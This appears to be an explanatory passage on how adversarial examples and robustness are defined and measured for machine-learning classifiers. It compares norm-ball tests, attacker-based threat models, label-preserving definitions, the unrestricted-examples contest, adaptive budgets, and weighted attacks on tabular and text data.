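The images within a distance ε of an original form a "norm ball" around it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm ball "highly limited" as a model of real attacks and do not claim that it matches human vision. They defend it because it is precise. A single counterexample refutes "no change with a 2-norm of up to 1.5 causes an error", but nobody can refute "this network resists small changes" without knowing what counts as small.

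A precise limit also allows precise measures of robustness. Carlini and colleagues give two common ones, where D is the chosen distance, L is a penalty for wrong answers, and E is the average over pictures x with labels y:

- worst-case loss: E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x;
- average minimum distance: E[ min D(x, x′) ], where the minimum runs over all x′ that the network f gets wrong.

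If the smallest changes that fool a network on four pictures are 1, 2, 6 and 11 brightness steps, an attacker with a budget of 8 steps can fool it on three of them, so robust accuracy is 25%. With a budget of 4, it is 50%. The average minimum distance is 5 steps whatever the budget, although a single picture that requires a large change can raise it a lot. Researchers are still developing tests of this kind, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks into ensembles.

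Such a test can also find rare failures, because an attack searches for them deliberately. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

Carlini and colleagues accept that passing the test doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they think failing it "almost certainly" implies failing against realistic attacks too. The hedge is necessary because an attacker who can only hold an object up to a camera can't set each pixel separately, so a failure that requires such control may never occur in practice. Also, if the ball is large enough to include images whose correct label is different, as it is for MNIST at 0.3, some apparent failures are correct answers.

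The main objection is that defenders solve only the artificial problem. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes a network that resisted attacks within an infinity-norm ball but broke when attackers switched to the 1-norm. Mathematical guarantees had the same limitation because each covered only a particular norm ball.

Defences can also make ordinary errors more common. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker may submit unaltered pictures until the network mislabels one, which they call the test set attack. A defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier. Whether the defence is worthwhile then depends on how often attackers appear. If it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by *a* percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by *b* points, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). For example,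 a loss of 3 points and a gain of 39 give a threshold of 3/42, or 7.1%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended network had that threshold, while another was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

Defenders of the norm ball can reply that it was meant for basic research. Goodfellow, who contributed to both papers, adds in a note to the Gilmer et al. paper that work on small perturbations is useful if it reveals techniques or shortcomings of networks in general. This reply is sound, but it gives researchers no reason to call the perturbations imperceptible, since they only need to state the norm and ε.

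### What the attacker needs

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it by up to ε. They propose starting with a real system and asking what an attacker would want from it and what could stop them. Depending on the answers, the attacker may have to make an indistinguishable change, preserve the content of a given picture, avoid suspicion, or deliver some content of their own, or may face none of these requirements.

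"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) looked for a product or service that someone could attack only with an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. A less visible change often helps the attacker, who can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone finds out. But an attacker who can't make the change invisible can usually make a visible one or start from a different picture.

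Viewers of the pirated boxing match want the upload to get past the filter, so the changes to the video can be visible. Some real pirates film a television screen. A copyright filter that withstands every pixel change of up to 8/255 but misses these recordings would stop almost no one.

Stealth matters more when people are guarding the system. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group banned from a site where cameras compare every face with a database. Guards watch the entrances but don't know the banned faces. A disguise has to mislead the cameras and still look to the guards like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. The group can send whichever member is easiest to disguise, so the attack has no fixed starting picture.

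A small change to the guards' job changes what counts as a successful attack. Without guards, the disguise can be as odd as the wearer likes. If the site instead admits only people on a list, and the guards compare each visitor with the photograph the system matched, the disguise must also fool the guards about who the wearer is.

This approach also shows when an attacker would not bother with adversarial examples. Researchers often describe subtle stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but an attacker could knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

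A definition based on known attackers leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of. In one of Gilmer and colleagues' tests, drawing a line across an MNIST digit at a random angle fooled the best defence of the time in a median of six tries. A defender who had prepared for altered backgrounds would not necessarily have prepared for lines. Results for a copyright filter also can't be compared with results for a face scanner, whereas norm-ball results on the same dataset can be compared with each other.

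Gilmer and colleagues would answer that partial protection against a real attack is worth having. They cite a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that could not stop every possible spam message but addressed the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time.

Borji sees no point in assuming that attackers must hide their changes, since nobody can watch every input to a system that processes millions of images. He wants networks to withstand any change that preserves the correct label.

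### Requiring the same label

Borji's definition has no distance in it. Let g(x) be the correct label of x according to some authority, such as a panel of experts, and suppose the network f labels the original correctly. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x).

The definition covers rotations, blur and changes of colour as well as noise.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, keep the norm limit and add the condition on the label. For them, a perturbation δ is adversarial if

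‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x) = g(x) = g(x + δ), and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

For pictures, g is human vision. Turning a 3 into an 8 is not an attack, because a person would also see the digit change. If the network already mislabelled the original, its mistake counts as an ordinary error.

Many papers leave the condition out, though it may seem obvious. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use by what they compare the network's new answer with. Prediction-change definitions use its old answer, corrupted-instance definitions use the correct label of the original input, and error-region definitions use the correct label of the altered input.

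A toy example shows how far the verdicts can differ. Each input is a row of ten switches, and each switch is up or down with equal probability. The correct label is "on" if the leftmost switch is up and "off" if it is down. An attacker may flip one switch. One classifier reads the leftmost switch, so it is always right. Another answers "on" every time and is right half the time. These are the shares of inputs on which an attack succeeds:

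| Definition | An attack succeeds if | Classifier that reads the switch | Classifier that always answers "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | 100% | 0% |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ g(x) | 100% | 50% |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ g(x′) | 0% | 100% |
| Suggala and colleagues | f(x) = g(x) = g(x′) and f(x′) ≠ g(x) | 0% | 0% |

When an attacker flips the leftmost switch, the perfect classifier correctly changes its answer. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count this as a failure. The other classifier never changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust under the prediction-change definition. But it fails every time under the error-region definition, because an attacker can always make sure the leftmost switch is down. Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, neither classifier has adversarial examples, and the second one's mistakes are ordinary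 errors.

The usual robustness test gives each perturbed input the same label as its original, so it follows the corrupted-instance definition. All four definitions agree if the classifier labels every original correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the correct label. Calling perturbations imperceptible implies that the second condition holds, which may be why papers seldom say which definition they use. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) reports that there is still no universally agreed definition.

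Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it guarantees that the altered input is really misclassified. However, it does not separate attacks from ordinary mistakes. If an attacker turns a "3" into an "8" that the network misclassifies, the attack counts, even though the network would also have misclassified an ordinary "8" of the same kind.

Networks can still be vulnerable under a better definition. For inputs made of n random bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that an attacker can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits, or 117 bits when n is 10,000. The result uses the error-region definition, so an error means that the classifier mislabels the altered input. Diochnos and colleagues do not claim that the result covers photographs, which are not random bits.

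### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, and some researchers have concluded that accuracy and robustness conflict. Suggala and colleagues argue that part of this conflict comes from the definition of an adversarial perturbation.

They illustrate this with points in two squares, each 2 units wide and 2 units apart. In the right-hand square 70% of the points are positive, and in the left-hand square 70% are negative. The best possible classifier draws its dividing line down the middle of the gap and mislabels 30% of the points. With an infinity-norm budget of up to 1, adversarial training under the usual definition still finds a classifier this good. With a larger budget, an attacker can push points across the line, and the usual definition penalises the classifier for labelling them by where they land. If training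 then puts enough weight on robustness, accuracy on unperturbed points falls.

Under Suggala and colleagues' definition, pushing a point across the line isn't an attack, because doing so changes its correct label. They prove that the conflict then disappears if the reference labels come from the best possible classifier and training can choose among all possible classifiers. In 2018 they left open whether the gap between classes in common datasets is wide enough for the usual perturbation budgets. Tramèr and colleagues have since used relabelled digits to show that MNIST's gap is too narrow for a budget of 0.3.

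The proof doesn't mean that ordinary training is enough. In another of their examples, a classifier's error rate is within two percentage points of the best possible, yet an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of inputs without changing the correct label. The classifier gives tiny weights to a great many irrelevant features, and the attacker shifts all of them at once.

This definition is hard to apply because someone has to supply g(x + δ) for every altered picture, and adversarial training produces millions of them. Suggala and colleagues suggest replacing people with a strong network trained on more data. But some attacks transfer from one network to another. If a perturbation fools both networks, the substitute's label changes too, and the definition treats this as a change in the correct label. It would therefore not count the original network's error as adversarial.

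### Any picture that people agree on

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) drops both the norm limit and the requirement that an attack start from an original picture. It proposes a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles and attackers may submit any image, such as a photograph with added noise, a rotated photograph, or an unaltered one that happens to confuse the model.

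Since there is no original whose label could be copied, people have to label every submission. An attack counts only if:

- at least three human judges all say that the image definitely shows one of the two objects and definitely not the other;
- the object is real, complete, unobstructed and takes up at least half of the image;
- the model gives the other label.

The model may also abstain. To prevent it from always abstaining, the organisers require it to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers can see all of the model's code. A single confident mistake breaks a defence, and the main prize goes to the first defence that survives for 90 days.

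Brown and colleagues allow any image at all because stopping a fixed set of attacks proves little. They planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks, and showed its limits by writing a "defence" that adds random noise to the picture and reports only the highest-scoring label. It completely stopped the two attacks that alter individual pixels, because both need steadier or more detailed feedback from the model. An attacker who knew about the trick could work around it.

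The contest's definition depends heavily on the judges. Suppose each of three judges independently has a 30% chance of calling a doubtful image "definitely a bird". All three will do so 2.7% of the time. A team may submit ten images a day, so with ten such images it has about a 24% chance that at least one will pass as unambiguous. Brown and colleagues allow defenders to appeal to a review board, which can ask for more judges or decide for itself, and so has final authority over the correct label.

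Restricting the contest to obvious birds and bicycles avoids most disputes about labels, but it also leaves out the cases where labels are hardest to determine. Three members of the public might agree on the wrong name for a moth, and three radiologists might never agree on a faint shadow. The proposal also has no measure of partial success, so a model that makes one confident mistake in a million attacks loses just like one that fails every time.

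Brown and colleagues chose the task because it is simple. If no model can reliably tell a clear bird from a clear bicycle, there is little point in starting with harder classes. A safety-critical system may be right to abstain on strange inputs, as long as a person or another system can take over.

### A budget for each input

People can't label every point in a norm ball, but the size of the ball could depend on how close the input is to another class. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes this under the name adaptive robustness. For a classifier h, let B^h(x) be the largest ball around x in which h always gives the same label. Let h* be a best possible classifier for the data. (The best classifier may not be unique, so the paper specifies one, which it calls margin-canonical.) The loss on an input x with label y is

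1 if h(x) ≠ y, or if B^h*(x) is not contained in B^h(x), and 0 otherwise.

The classifier therefore has to keep its answer constant wherever the best classifier does, but no further.

Return to the two invented species of brown bird, which differ only in a pale wing bar. A budget of ε can change the bar's contrast by 2ε. Suppose that the best classifier answers "barred" whenever the contrast is above 10, while the classifier under test requires a contrast above 16:

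| Contrast in the photograph | Best classifier's label is stable up to | Tested classifier's label is stable up to | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ε = 10 | ε = 7 | 1 |
| 20 | ε = 5 | ε = 2 | 1 |
| 14 | ε = 2 | (wrong without an attack) | 1 |
| 0 | ε = 5 | ε = 8 | 0 |

With a fixed budget of 4, the tested classifier would pass on the bird with a contrast of 30, although it stops answering "barred" too early as contrast falls. The fixed budget would also wrongly require every classifier to call the bird with a contrast of 14 "barred" after an attacker reduced its contrast to 6. The adaptive budget avoids both problems, and the best classifier's adaptive loss is no higher than its ordinary error.

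But nobody knows the best classifier for real photographs. According to the paper, the loss can't be estimated from a sample of data in any straightforward way, and the paper proposes a substitute that can. The exact version also counts even a small error as a failure. If the tested classifier switched at a contrast of 11 instead of 16, it would still fail on every barred bird, because its stable region would always end half a step too soon.

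A ball also has the same radius in every direction, but label-change distances, like visibility thresholds, can differ between directions within one picture. The wing bar limits the budget for a photograph to 5, even for changes that don't affect the bar, such as brightening the sky by 20. An adaptive ball therefore leaves many harmless changes untested, although it prevents the test from requiring wrong answers.

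### Tables: which columns an expert checks

A loan application has no visual threshold. Every number is printed in full, and an expert who compared the altered form with the original would see each change at once. Ballet and colleagues therefore weight each change by the attention that an expert is likely to pay to that column. If r is the list of changes and v the list of weights, the perceptibility of the attack depends on

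‖v ⊙ r‖ₚ,

where ⊙ means that each change is multiplied by its column's weight. The altered form must also belong to a set A of coherent forms, which excludes a negative age, for instance.

Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and the number of pets a weight of 0.1, with both columns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Raising income by 0.2 counts as 0.18. Moving the number of pets from one end of its range to the other counts as only 0.10. The attack minimises

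L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖ₚ,

where L measures how far the model is from giving the answer t that the applicant wants, and λ sets the price of a noticeable change.

Ballet and colleagues compared this attack with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest unweighted change. They also measured the distance from each applicant to the most similar other applicant. All distances in the table use the weights:

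| Dataset | Success rate | Weighted change | DeepFool's weighted change | Nearest other applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.091 |
| Default Credit Card | 86% | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| Australian Credit | 97% | 0.210 | 0.263 | 0.055 |
| Lending Club | 94% | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.062 |

Attackers who avoided the important columns succeeded less often than DeepFool, which succeeded almost every time. On three of the datasets, the altered form was closer to the original than another applicant's form typically was. On the Australian data, the change was nearly four times the distance to the nearest applicant, which is hard to call small even though it scored better than DeepFool's change.

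The correlations behind these weights are only a stand-in for an expert's attention. A loan officer may look hardest at something else, such as a figure that is easy to check against a payslip. The weights could instead be based on which columns loan officers say they check, or on recordings of which ones they check.

Better weights would not detect implausible combinations, such as an age of 19 with 15 years in the same job, where each value is unremarkable on its own. In the experiments, the program only kept each column within the range found in the data. It treated whole numbers as continuous, so an altered form could contain a fractional number of pets, and it dropped categories without a natural order, such as the purpose of a loan. A definition based on credibility would require testing the form as a whole, ideally by mixing altered forms with genuine ones and asking experts which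 they doubt.

### Text: meaning and naturalness

Readers can see almost any edit to a text. (There are exceptions, such as replacing a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks identical.) The number of edits is also a poor guide to what has changed. Take a restaurant review that contains the sentence "The food is not bad":

| Altered sentence | Characters changed | Same meaning? | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
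| The food is now bad | 1 | no | yes |
| The food is nto bad | 2 | yes | no |
| There is nothing wrong with the food | most | yes | yes |

A one-character limit on edits would allow the only sentence that reverses the meaning and exclude the other two. Testing a text attack therefore means checking separately whether readers would still give the text its original label and whether it reads like something a person would write.

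Which requirements an altered text must meet depends on the attacker's situation. A spammer who misspells a drug's name only needs readers to work out what is for sale. Someone who posts fake reviews needs them to look genuine, but no reader will compare them with an earlier version. Even "nto" for "not" might pass, because real reviews contain typos.

As with photographs, the share of altered reviews that readers find suspicious means little unless it is compared with the share of genuine reviews they find suspicious. Automated scores for similarity of meaning can save time, but they rely on language models that may have the same weaknesses as the model under attack. If a score rated "not bad" and "now bad" as nearly identical, a change that reversed the meaning of a review would be counted as preserving it.

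### What each definition asks of people

None of these definitions requires a just noticeable difference, but most of them still need human judgment somewhere:

| Definition | What people have to supply | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball as an artificial test | evidence that ε is too small to change labels | rotations, crops and everything else outside the ball |
| Attacker's needs | knowledge of who sees the input and what they would reject | attacks that nobody anticipated |
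| Same label within ε | a label for each altered input | harmless changes larger than ε |
| Any unambiguous input | unanimous labels for each attack | errors on ambiguous inputs |
| Budget for each input | enough labels to locate the boundaries between classes | harmless changes beyond the nearest boundary |
| Weighted columns in a table | the attention experts pay to each column | attacks that have to alter heavily weighted columns |
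| Meaning and naturalness of text | readers' judgments of both | attacks that work despite odd wording |

A norm-ball test can run on 10,000 pictures without anyone looking at them. If three people each labelled one altered version of every picture, they would make 30,000 judgments. Bartoldson and colleagues reduced the work by showing people only the altered pictures that their network had mislabelled.

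That shortcut misses images that an attacker has altered so that the correct label changes but the network still gives the old one. Finding them requires a separate search for changes that alter people's answers but not the network's, which Tramèr and colleagues carried out on MNIST digits.
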